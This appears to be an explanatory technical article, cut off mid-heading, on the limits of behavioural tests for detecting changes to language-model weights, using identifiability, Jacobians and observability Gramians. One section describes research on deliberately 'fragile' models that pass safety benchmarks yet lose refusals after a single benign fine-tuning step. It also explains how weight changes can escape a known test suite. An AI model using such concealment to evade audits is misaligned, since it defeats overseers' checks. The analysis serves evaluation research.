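# What behavioral evaluations can and cannot detect about changes to model weights

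## What does it mean for an evaluation to detect a change in weights?

A behavioral evaluation tests a language model by giving it chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and auditors and customers run them on models they can reach only through an online service. Each result applies to the model as it was when tested. Models change afterward, often without notice, so anyone who relies on an old result needs to know whether repeating the test would reveal the change. That depends on the kind of change, the test inputs, and how much of each output the tester records.

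In mathematical terms a language model is a function of an input x, the text it has received so far, and of its weights θ, the numbers (often billions of them) that training sets. From these it computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and the software draws the next token from them, appends it to the text and starts again. The temperature T sets how random the draw is. Near zero, the top token wins almost every time.

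A weight change is the difference δ = θ₁ − θ₀ between the current weights and those of a baseline model, the version whose behavior is on record. Most changes are routine. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, and further reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, pruning sets some weights to zero, and editing alters selected weights to change, for example, a single fact. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a newer cause, models that edit themselves. Attackers can also change weights, and Google (2025) lists slight alterations among the ways they could tamper with a model between training and use.

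### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Detailed user reports helped Anthropic isolate them. A fuller postmortem on September 17 described three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31, misconfigured servers corrupted text during generation, and a compiler bug affected the step that picks out the most likely tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that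 the faults went undetected for weeks.

These faults were in the system that runs the model, and the weights did not change. Anthropic wrote that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and gave as one reason that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The case still bears on weight changes, because a weight change with the same effect on the outputs would have passed the same evaluations.

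Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in its coding tool, none of them in the model's weights. One was an added instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from it, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

### What a suite records

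An evaluation suite consists of a fixed set of inputs, a rule for what the tester records of each output (the observation level), and a rule for scoring the record. A probe is an input chosen to reveal a change. The most detailed observation level in common use is the probabilities that the model assigns to candidate tokens, which services report as logarithms. The sampled text is less detailed, and a score alone, such as right or wrong, is less detailed still.

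Each step from a model's token probabilities to a test score discards information. Suppose a token's probability moves from 60% to 90%. A tester who records probabilities sees the whole shift, and one who samples text many times can estimate it, but one who always takes the most likely token gets the same text before and after. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) raises this objection to the usual audits of online models, which ask short-answer questions and take the most likely token each time. It adds that if the tester records only whether an answer passes an automatic check, the measured distance between two models can be exactly zero even though their output distributions differ.

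A tester's access limits which evaluations are possible. Black-box access shows only the output text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes to produce an output. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, supplied log probabilities.

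The same authors tested how much the observation level matters by deleting growing fractions of the weights of five small open models. Log probabilities for a single output token reliably separated the pruned model from the original when one weight in 1,024 was gone. A 100-question algebra benchmark detected the change only when one weight in 16 was gone, and a comparison of sampled texts only when half were. A suite's sensitivity also depends on properties other than its observation level, which helps explain why the texts did worse than the benchmark scores. The authors sampled the texts at temperature 1 and the benchmark answers at 0.1, so the texts were far more random, and they used only 25 prompts for the texts, compared with 100 for the benchmark.

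### Has anything changed, what has changed, and does it matter?

People who speak of "detecting a change" may mean any of these, and evidence that settles one can be worthless for another.

Anyone who holds the weight file can easily check whether it has changed by using a cryptographic hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short digest. NIST, the US standards agency, states that with its approved functions, any change to the input will very probably change the digest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in practice. The publisher signs a list of hashes of the weight, configuration and tokenizer files, and a recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them. If the digests match, the files are, for all practical purposes, identical. A mismatch shows only that something differs,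 because rounding one weight in its last binary digit changes the digest as thoroughly as a month of retraining does. A hash comparison is therefore informative about safety only when the files match. It also checks the stored file rather than the running service, so it would not have detected the Claude faults, and customers of an online model have no file to hash.

To find out what has changed, an evaluation has to describe a difference. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a procedure for this. One language model reads paired responses from two models and describes a suspected difference between them in plain language. A second language model then scores how well fresh responses fit that description, without being told which model produced them. The procedure keeps the description only if the two models' scores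 differ by more than chance would explain.

A digest or a statistical difference can show that a model has changed, but judging whether the change matters for safety also requires a standard of harm. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3 8B on computer code, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original's. After 42 training steps, their test had a better than even chance of detecting the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had affected text unrelated to the code, but that doesn't show that the model had become dangerous. Mistaking a harmless change for a dangerous one is less serious than assuming the weights are unchanged because the refusal rate on a suite of harmful requests held steady. A steady rate describes the model's behavior only on those requests, and the weights may still have changed a lot.

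### Detection as a hypothesis test

A model's outputs vary even when its weights have not changed. Sampling is the obvious reason, but log probabilities also fluctuate, because the arithmetic for one request depends slightly on the hardware and on the other requests the server processes alongside it. In a 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, GPT-4.1 received the single letter "x" as a prompt for two weeks, and its log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average. A test that required exactly equal log probabilities would have reported a change every day.

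The remedy is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, and the tester reports a change only when the data would be surprising if that were true. Chauvin and colleagues collect N responses before a possible change and N after, average each token's log probability within each group, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Then they pool the responses, split them at random into two new groups, recompute the difference, and repeat this many times. If fewer than, say, 5% of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one, they report a change.

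That 5% is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test reports a change when there is none, and the tester chooses it. Power is the probability that the test reports a change when there is one. The tester can't set it directly because it depends on the change. Gao and colleagues held the false-alarm rate at 5% and reached a median power of 77.4% across several alterations with about ten samples per prompt, but the same test had far less power against weights that were only rounded to 16 bits.

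Ordinary benchmarks can have little statistical power. On a suite of 100 independent pass-or-fail questions where the baseline model passes 90%, chance alone makes the difference between two runs vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore only flag an observed drop of about 7 points or more. If the true pass rate has fallen by 3 points, the test will detect it roughly one time in five.

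The literature does not define the null hypothesis consistently. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues write it as θ₀ = θ₁, equality of weights, while Gao and colleagues and Cai and colleagues write it as equality of output distributions over a given range of prompts. Outputs provide direct evidence only about the second hypothesis. Either hypothesis can be true when the other is false, because different weights can produce the same outputs on every prompt in the range, and a serving fault can alter the outputs of unchanged weights. If a behavioral test detects no change, the weights may be the same, or they may differ in a way that affects the outputs on these prompts too little for the test to detect.

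### The Jacobian, in a model with two weights

Linear algebra makes "do not register" precise. Imagine a toy model that either refuses a question or answers it, and let the log-odds of refusal be

−3 + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

where u₁ is 1 if the question concerns making a toxin and 0 otherwise, and u₂ is 1 if the question is in English and 0 if it is in French. The baseline weights are w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 0. The toy refuses toxin questions in either language about 95% of the time, and harmless ones about 5% of the time.

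Suppose the suite contains one probe, an English toxin question, and the tester records the log-odds. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each recorded output changes when each weight changes slightly. It has a row for each recorded output and a column for each weight, so here it is the single row (1, 1). Changing the weights by δ = (−3, +3) changes the recorded output by −3 + 3 = 0. But on the French toxin question, which is not in the suite, the same change lowers the log-odds from 3 to 0 and refusals from 95% to 50%.

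The null space of a Jacobian is the set of weight changes it sends to zero, here all multiples of (1, −1). The Jacobian's rank is the number of independent directions of weight change that affect the outputs, here one. The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of weights. A thousand more English toxin questions would only repeat the same row and leave the rank at one, but a single French toxin question would add the row (1, 0), raising the rank to two and leaving only the zero change in the null space.

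In the toy example, detection also depends on how much detail the tester records. If the tester includes the French question but records only the likelier of the two responses, the log-odds could fall from 3 to 0.1 without changing the record.

A real model's outputs are not linear in its weights, so the Jacobian at the baseline weights gives a first-order approximation of the response, which holds for small changes. Directions in the Jacobian's null space are unobservable for that suite. If a suite records 20 log probabilities on each of 10,000 prompts, its Jacobian has 200,000 rows, so for a model with 8 billion weights the null space has at least 7,999,800,000 dimensions.

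A change in a randomly chosen direction will almost surely have some part outside the null space, provided the Jacobian is not zero, and that part moves the outputs. The observability Gramian, a matrix summed over the probes, measures how far they move. Using only the single-letter prompt "x", which had nothing to do with the training data, Chauvin and colleagues detected much of the fine-tuning they tried. The concern is changes that are not random, particularly those that someone has fitted to the suite.

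### The correspondence with system identification

Long before language models existed, engineers studied this problem in system identification, the discipline of inferring a system from its inputs and outputs. One of its central concepts is observability, which is whether the outputs are enough to work out the system's internal state, the variables that engineers cannot measure directly. Villaverde (2025), in *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori*, explains that a parameter is a state variable that stays constant, so identifiability, the possibility of inferring parameters from outputs, is a special case of observability.

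*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) applies the same idea to neural networks. It writes the network's prediction as ŷ = h(θ, u), where the weights θ are the hidden state of a "static" system, u is the system's inputs, and the observed data are noisy measurements. With these definitions, the training method called online natural gradient is exactly an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that navigation systems use to estimate a vehicle's position from imperfect sensors. These terms correspond to the parts of an evaluation as follows.

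| System identification | Testing a language model |
|---|---|
| Unknown constant state | Weights θ |
| Input signal | Prompts |
| Sensors | Recorded outputs |
| Sensor noise | Random sampling and numerical fluctuation |
| Observability matrix | Jacobian, stacked over the probes |
| Input design | Choice of probes |

For a system that changes over time, the rows of the observability matrix come from the output and its successive time derivatives, and the state is locally recoverable if the matrix's rank equals the number of state variables. Weights don't change during a test, so new rows can come only from new prompts or from recording more of each output.

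An engineer needs full rank to recover the whole state, and no practical suite comes close to that for a model with billions of weights. Detecting a change can require a much lower rank. The toy suite, with its single English question, has rank one and cannot determine both weights, but it would have detected a change of (−3, 0), because the recorded log-odds would have dropped from 3 to 0.

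## Which weight changes leave every output the same, and are they harmless?

In the toy refusal model, a single French question exposed a change that the English suite missed. But some weight changes leave the output the same on every possible input, so no prompt can reveal them. Every standard neural network allows such changes.

### Structural identifiability

In system identification, a model is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its parameters uniquely. Transtrum, Hart and Qiu (2014), in *Information topology identifies emergent model classes*, separate a global version of this condition from a local one. Under global identifiability, no other parameter values anywhere in the permitted range would produce the same data. Local identifiability rules out only the other values in some neighborhood of the true ones, so a distant set of parameters may still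 fit equally well. (Practical identifiability, by contrast, concerns what a realistic number of noisy observations can determine.)

Perfect behavioral data for a language model would be its exact next-token probabilities for every possible text. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the fiber of a function as the set of all weight settings that compute it. Global identifiability means that the fiber contains only one setting, and local identifiability means that the model's setting is an isolated point of the fiber. Unlimited testing could establish which fiber a model belongs to, but not which setting in that fiber it has.

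### Changes that no input can reveal

The simplest such change is to swap two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. After the swap, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of h neurons has h! equivalent orderings. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, according to Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*. The number of equivalent orderings for one such layer, 3,072!, has more than 9,000 digits.

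Rescaling works for neurons that use ReLU, the function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the network's function as it was. Take a network with one hidden neuron,

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

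Rescaling by c = 10 gives w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 0.3. At x = 1, the original outputs 3 × 2 = 6 and the rescaled copy outputs 0.3 × 20 = 6. At x = 5 both output 30, and at any negative x both output 0. Since c can be any positive number, the equivalent weights form a continuous curve. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts the redundancy of a hidden layer with d neurons as d free scaling factors and d! orderings. The scaling factors depend on the nonlinear function. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, for which this rescaling fails.

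Attention layers, which move information between tokens, allow a larger set of such changes. Each attention head multiplies the token vectors by a query matrix and a key matrix, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key sets how much information passes between them. Only the dot product affects the output, so the queries and keys can change together as long as their dot products stay the same. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the second, then halving the first coordinate of every key and doubling the second, gives (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), whose dot product is also 5. More generally, the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the keys are multiplied by the inverse of its transpose. Zhao and colleagues describe the same freedom for a head's value and output matrices, which carry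 the information itself, and note that whole heads can also be swapped.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, each 64 numbers wide. If the matrices have full rank, each head's query and key weights can change along 64² = 4,096 dimensions without changing the model's output, and its value and output weights can change along another 4,096. Across the model, that makes about 1.2 million free dimensions, or 1% of the number of weights. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Most changes of basis would disturb those rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that only a rotation and a rescaling within each two-dimensional plane leave the output the same, which cuts the query and key freedom of a 64-wide head from 4,096 dimensions to 64.

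If a neuron never activates, whatever the input, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output. In a ReLU network, every layer after the first receives inputs that are zero or positive. If a neuron there has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is always negative, so it always outputs zero. If a neuron is inactive only on the evaluation suite's prompts, the suite also can't detect changes to its outgoing weights, but another prompt may activate the neuron, and those changes can then affect the output.

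### The link to Fisher information

When a continuous family of weights gives the same outputs, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights has a rank lower than the number of weights. In the one-neuron network at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, each positive input x contributes the row (3x, 2x), and each negative input contributes a row of zeros. For a positive input, a small change in the direction (2, −3) changes the output by 6x − 6x = 0 to first order. Every row is a multiple of (3, 2), so the rank stays at one no matter how many inputs the tester adds.

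Statisticians express the same fact through the Fisher information matrix. One takes the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weights, multiplies it by its transpose, and averages over the outputs the model might produce. With Gaussian noise of variance τ² on the outputs, the result is JᵀJ/τ², where J is the Jacobian. For the one-neuron network with the single input x = 1 and τ = 1, the matrix has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). Its determinant is 36 − 36 = 0, so the matrix is singular, which means the output gives no information about weight changes in some direction, here (2, −3).

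Little, Heidenreich and Li (2010), in *Parameter Identifiability and Redundancy*, state Thomas Rothenberg's classical 1971 theorem as follows. Suppose the Fisher information matrix has constant rank in a neighborhood of θ and some minor regularity conditions hold. Then θ is locally identifiable if and only if the matrix is non-singular at θ. The constant-rank condition is necessary. If a model's output is θ³ plus noise, the derivative at θ = 0 is zero, so the Fisher information is also zero, yet no other value of θ gives the same output. The theorem does not apply there because the rank is zero at θ = 0 and one everywhere else.

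Neural networks fail the test wherever a continuous family of equivalent weights passes through a point, because the direction along that family carries no information. For ReLU rescaling and for changes of basis in attention, that means almost everywhere. Networks without such families can still fail at particular points. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, use the network

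f(x) = γ + δ · σ(α + βx),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1 the output is ½ for every x. With γ = ½ and δ = 0 it is also ½ for every x, and α and β can be anything. They also cite a condition, due to Kenji Fukumizu, under which the Fisher matrix of a network is non-singular. A network that meets it is locally identifiable, but swapping its neurons still gives distant weights with the same function, so global identifiability fails anyway.

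### What is proved, and for which networks

It is easy to check that a given transformation preserves a network's function, but much harder to prove that no others do. For networks that use the S-shaped function tanh, Zhao and colleagues report that mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under stated conditions, two networks with the same function differ only by neuron swaps and sign flips.

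In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, almost all weights have only the equivalents that swaps and rescalings produce. With more layers, "hidden" symmetries can appear. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that create them and proves that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a positive-measure set of weights has none. In the paper's experiments, hidden symmetries were less common in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

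In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe, for typical weights in one class of three-layer networks, all the weights that compute the same function. They also give an algorithm for that class that decides in polynomial time whether two sets of weights compute the same function. They construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking layer by layer is not enough in general. They write that the structure of deeper ReLU networks remains largely uncharacterized.

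In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) listed deep attention networks as an open problem. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, has since solved a simplified case, a stack of single-head attention layers in which every token can attend to every other. For almost all weights, the network's input-output function determines only the combined effect of the value matrices and, for each layer, the product of the query and key matrices in the coordinates of the original input. In an example with three layers, token vectors of length four and queries of length two, the network has 96 weights. Of the 96 independent directions in which they can change, 52 affect the outputs and 44 do not.

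At some exceptional weight settings, far more changes leave every output the same. If the queries and keys of a layer always give a dot product of zero, each token draws equally on every token, and all tokens leave the layer with the same vector. Later attention layers then average identical vectors, so their own queries and keys don't affect the result. Konda writes that in one three-layer network where the tokens merge this way, an input–output audit cannot determine even whether the last layer's query–key product is zero. Skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, can counteract the merging. Real language models have skip connections, several heads per layer and masks that stop tokens from drawing on later ones, and Konda leaves all three to future work. For those models, the known transformations give only a lower bound on the weight changes that testing cannot detect.

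### Why a gradient step can separate identical models

These changes are harmless as long as nobody alters the model again. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the model responds to every prompt as it did before, including prompts attackers haven't invented yet.

Konda states a condition that limits this reassurance. A property of the weights can be inferred from the function only if every set of weights that computes that function has that property. Refusing a certain request today meets this condition, but how the model will behave after its next modification does not, because modifications act on the weights. Suppose an engineer prunes both versions of the one-neuron network by deleting every weight smaller than 0.5. The original, with weights 2 and 3, is unchanged, while the rescaled copy loses its outgoing weight of 0.3 and then always outputs zero.

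Training separates equivalent copies in a similar way. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, the measure of error, with respect to that weight. In the one-neuron network, the slope for w₁ depends on the size of w₂, and the slope for w₂ depends on the size of w₁. If the training example is x = 1 with a target of 5, both copies output 6 and have an error of 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the original's gradient is (3, 2). A step size of 0.01 moves its weights to 1.97 and 2.98, which lowers its output to 5.87, slightly closer to the target. The rescaled copy's gradient is (0.3, 20). The same step size moves its weights to 19.997 and 0.1, which lowers its output to 2.00, far past the target.

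Further training does not necessarily bring the weights back together. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) studies quantities that stay constant during gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One such quantity in the one-neuron network is w₁² − w₂², which is −5 for the original and 399.91 for the rescaled copy. The two can therefore never reach the same weights under gradient flow, even on the same data.

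### Bakman and colleagues' theorem

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) uses this dependence to prove that no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. The paper calls a model aligned if it produces none of a specified set of undesirable input–output pairs, and robustly aligned if that remains true after one gradient step on a given batch of data, whatever the step size. It also proves that, apart from degenerate cases, for any set of undesirable pairs and any batch, some aligned models are not robustly aligned.

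The proof considers a network whose last part consists of two linear layers, W₁ followed by W₂, with a single number as output. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A leaves the function unchanged, because A and its inverse cancel. After one step of size η on the squared loss, with the rest of the network frozen, the output at some other input x₀ becomes

f(x₀) − η(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ − ηx̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + a term without S,

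where S = AAᵀ and x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by the model's error on it. The matrix A had no effect on the output before the step, but now S does. Bakman and colleagues show that a suitable S gives the updated model any chosen output at x₀, including a forbidden one. The two versions respond identically to every query before the update, so every black-box test must return the same result for both, although one will stay aligned and the other won't.

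The formula also shows that if A only swaps neurons or rotates the basis, S is the identity matrix, so the updated models agree under plain gradient descent. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts the step for each weight separately, so a rotation can make the updated models differ. For a given step size, a large change in the output at x₀ requires an S that greatly stretches or shrinks some directions. Weights that unbalanced might look odd to someone who could inspect them.

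A second theorem shows that, again outside degenerate cases, one can choose the outputs after the update at up to h − 2 different inputs, where h is the width of the hidden layer. The amount of concealed misbehavior can therefore grow in proportion to the width.

### The experiments and their limits

Bakman and colleagues tested whether anything similar is possible in language models by preparing fragile versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They evaluated each before and after a single gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples from Alpaca, a public dataset. They measured refusal by giving the models harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and having another model judge whether each response was safe. They measured honesty by accuracy on trivia questions, and privacy by how well the model answered questions about fictitious authors whose details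 it was supposed to have forgotten.

| Score before → after one step | Original Llama | Fragile Llama | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses on AdvBench | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 | 0.948 → 0.044 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 | 0.614 → 0.126 |
| Recovery of "forgotten" facts | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 |

On two other sets of harmful requests, the fragile models' safety scores fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5. The original Mistral's score fell much less than its fragile version's, from 0.852 to 0.809 on AdvBench.

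The effect depended on the data in the update and the size of the step. Other Alpaca examples also triggered it, and so, for the most part, did Dolly, a different instruction dataset, though it barely affected the fragile Llama's honesty. Mathematics problems largely did not trigger it. After a step on those, the fragile Llama still scored 0.923 on AdvBench and recovered none of the forgotten facts. With a step ten times smaller, attempts to produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterward were unsuccessful.

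The theorem does not apply to these models because their outputs before the update only resemble those of a sound model. The paper concedes that a sufficiently comprehensive test might tell the two apart, but responds that someone who knows a fixed benchmark in advance can make sure a fragile model passes it. This response is reasonable for published benchmarks, but it is weaker than the theorem, which covers every possible query.

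Bakman and colleagues also created this fragility deliberately. They do not claim that it commonly emerges in standard training, and they leave open whether it arises naturally at all. They suspect that milder forms may do so, such as misalignment after many harmless updates. Some of the earlier work they cite supports this suspicion, including a finding that overfitting a model on as few as ten benign examples can break its refusals.

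The result matters most to people who test a model and then train it further, such as companies that fine-tune an open model on their own documents. They can rerun the test suite after each update. Because they hold the weights, they can also test a trial update before committing to the real one, which a customer with access only to the outputs cannot do.

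## How does an observability Gramian show what a test suite can see?

When a weight change affects some outputs, a tester needs to know how strongly a particular test suite responds to it. The rank of the Jacobian only counts the directions of weight change that produce a response. The observability Gramian also gives the size of the response. Control engineers developed it for physical systems that move, where it is easiest to understand.

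### A cart on a track

Consider a system that advances in steps,

x_{k+1} = A x_k,  y_k = C x_k.

The vector x is the state and y holds the sensor readings. The matrix A turns each state into the next one, and C turns a state into sensor readings. Boyacıoğlu, Schwarze and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Inspired Measurement Observability*, call a system observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite time uniquely determine any unknown initial state x₀. After k steps the state is A^k x₀, so the sensor readings are CA^k x₀. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on gives the observability matrix, and the system is observable if and only if the rank of this matrix equals the number of state variables.

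Suppose a cart rolls without friction, and its starting position p and velocity v are unknown. A position sensor reads p at the start and p + v one second later, so the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1). These rows have rank two, so the readings determine both unknowns. The first reading is p, and subtracting it from the second gives v. A speedometer would give the row (0, 1) every time, so no number of readings would determine where the cart started.

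The observability Gramian over T steps is the sum

W = Σ (CA^k)ᵀ(CA^k), with k running from 0 to T − 1.

x₀ᵀWx₀ equals Σ |CA^k x₀|², the sum of the squared readings from the starting state x₀. Because the system is linear, it also equals the total squared difference between the readings from two starting states that differ by x₀. With enough steps, W has full rank exactly when the system is observable.

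The eigenvalues of W show how strongly the sensors respond to each eigenvector, which the rank does not show. If the starting state is an eigenvector of length one, its eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared readings it produces. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that the sensors miss that direction entirely. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (Brace, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues as the most and least observable modes.

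For the cart, W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382. The sensor responds most when the cart starts further along and faster, since both differences raise the second reading. It responds least when the cart starts further along but slower, because the two differences partly cancel in the second reading.

### Weights as a state that never moves

Yang, Lopez and Müller (2026), in *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks*, write a network in this form, with its weights as the constant state:

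w_{t+1} = w_t,  y_t = h(w_t, u_t),

where u_t is the input at step t. The weights stay put, so A is the identity matrix, and each new prompt acts as a different sensor. For prompt i, the Jacobian Jᵢ of the recorded outputs takes the place of CA^k, and the Gramian becomes

W = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ, summed over the probes.

Engineers use a related matrix, the identifiability Gramian, to study systems that change over time and have unknown constants. To compute it, Himpe and Ohlberger (2013), in *A Unified Software Framework for Empirical Gramians*, add the constants to the state as variables that never change and compute the Gramian of the enlarged system. They then subtract a term for output differences that a different initial state could also explain. A language model doesn't need this subtraction if the tester writes the whole prompt. If a provider adds hidden instructions, they act like an unknown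 initial state, and a change in them can look like a change in the weights.

Now let the weights change by a small δ. To first order, the outputs on prompt i change by Jᵢδ. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the suite gives

Σ |Jᵢδ|² = Σ δᵀJᵢᵀJᵢδ = δᵀWδ.

The suite's squared first-order response to δ is δᵀWδ. This is a sum of squares over the probes, so it is zero exactly when no probe responds to first order. The null space of W is therefore the set of unobservable directions.

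In the toy refusal model, for example, the English toxin question has the Jacobian (1, 1), so a suite with only that question gives a W whose four entries are all 1. For the change δ = (−3, +3), δᵀWδ is 9 − 18 + 9 = 0. Adding the French question adds the row (1, 0) to the Jacobian, and W becomes the same matrix as for the cart. δᵀWδ is then 18 − 18 + 9 = 9, the square of the 3-point drop in log-odds on the French question.

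Gramians are additive, and Brace and colleagues use this property to choose sensor positions along a vibrating beam. For an evaluation suite, additivity lets a tester compute each prompt's JᵢᵀJᵢ once and compare candidate suites by summing the matrices. It also means that adding a prompt can never reduce δᵀWδ for any δ.

The eigenvalues depend on how one measures the size of a weight change. The one-neuron network with weights 2 and 3 has Jacobian (3, 2) at x = 1, so W has eigenvalues 13 and 0. The rescaled copy, with weights 20 and 0.3, computes the same function, but its Jacobian is (0.3, 20) and its eigenvalues are about 400 and 0. Rescaling changes how far the output moves per unit of weight change, but not the rank of W. Comparing eigenvalues between models, or between layers of one model, therefore requires a reason to treat a unit of change in one weight as equal to a unit in another.

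### Weighting the response by noise

An output change of 0.1 is obvious if repeated readings scatter by 0.01, and very hard to notice if they scatter by 10. The remedy is to weight each prompt's contribution by the inverse of its noise covariance Rᵢ:

F = Σ JᵢᵀRᵢ⁻¹Jᵢ.

If the noise is Gaussian, independent between readings and unaffected by the weights, F is the Fisher information matrix, which reduces to W/τ² when every reading has the same variance τ². *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (Powel and Morgansen, 2020) treats the more general case for physical systems and bounds the Fisher information by the rate at which the Gramian grows times the largest singular value of the inverse noise covariance.

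In continuous time, the observability Gramian and the Fisher information matrix don't match exactly. *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (2021) explains that the Gramian is an integral over time while the Fisher information is a sum over measurements, so the two approach each other only in certain limits and up to a scaling factor. An evaluation suite avoids this mismatch because prompts come one at a time, so both matrices are sums. The noise weights still matter. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) writes the Fisher matrix of a language model as the plain average of JᵀJ, which is correct only if all the recorded outputs have equal and independent noise.

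Sampled tokens do not meet that condition, because the random draw is itself the noise. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of the logits for prompt i, and p the vector of token probabilities at temperature 1. If the model draws token a, the gradient of its log-probability is Jᵢᵀ(e_a − p), where e_a has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this gradient by its transpose and averaging over the possible draws gives

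Fᵢ = Jᵢᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jᵢ,

and the matrix in the middle is the covariance of the drawn token. A response of many tokens contributes one such term for each token, given the text before it, averaged over the texts that the model might write.

With two possible responses, as in the toy refusal model, the middle factor reduces to p(1 − p). It equals 0.045 at log-odds of 3, where the model refuses about 95% of the time, and 0.25 at even odds. So when a tester sees only sampled responses, a response to a prompt at log-odds of 3 gives about 18% as much information as a response to a prompt at even odds with the same Jacobian.

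Fisher information also measures how different the model's outputs look before and after a change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average, over outputs drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a small weight change it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

The first-order term vanishes because the probabilities must still add up to 1. If the toy model's log-odds fall from 3 to 2.9 on some prompt, the formula gives ½ × 0.0452 × 0.01 = 0.000226, while the exact divergence is 0.000233. A test needs more queries to detect a smaller divergence.

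### Three weights and two probes

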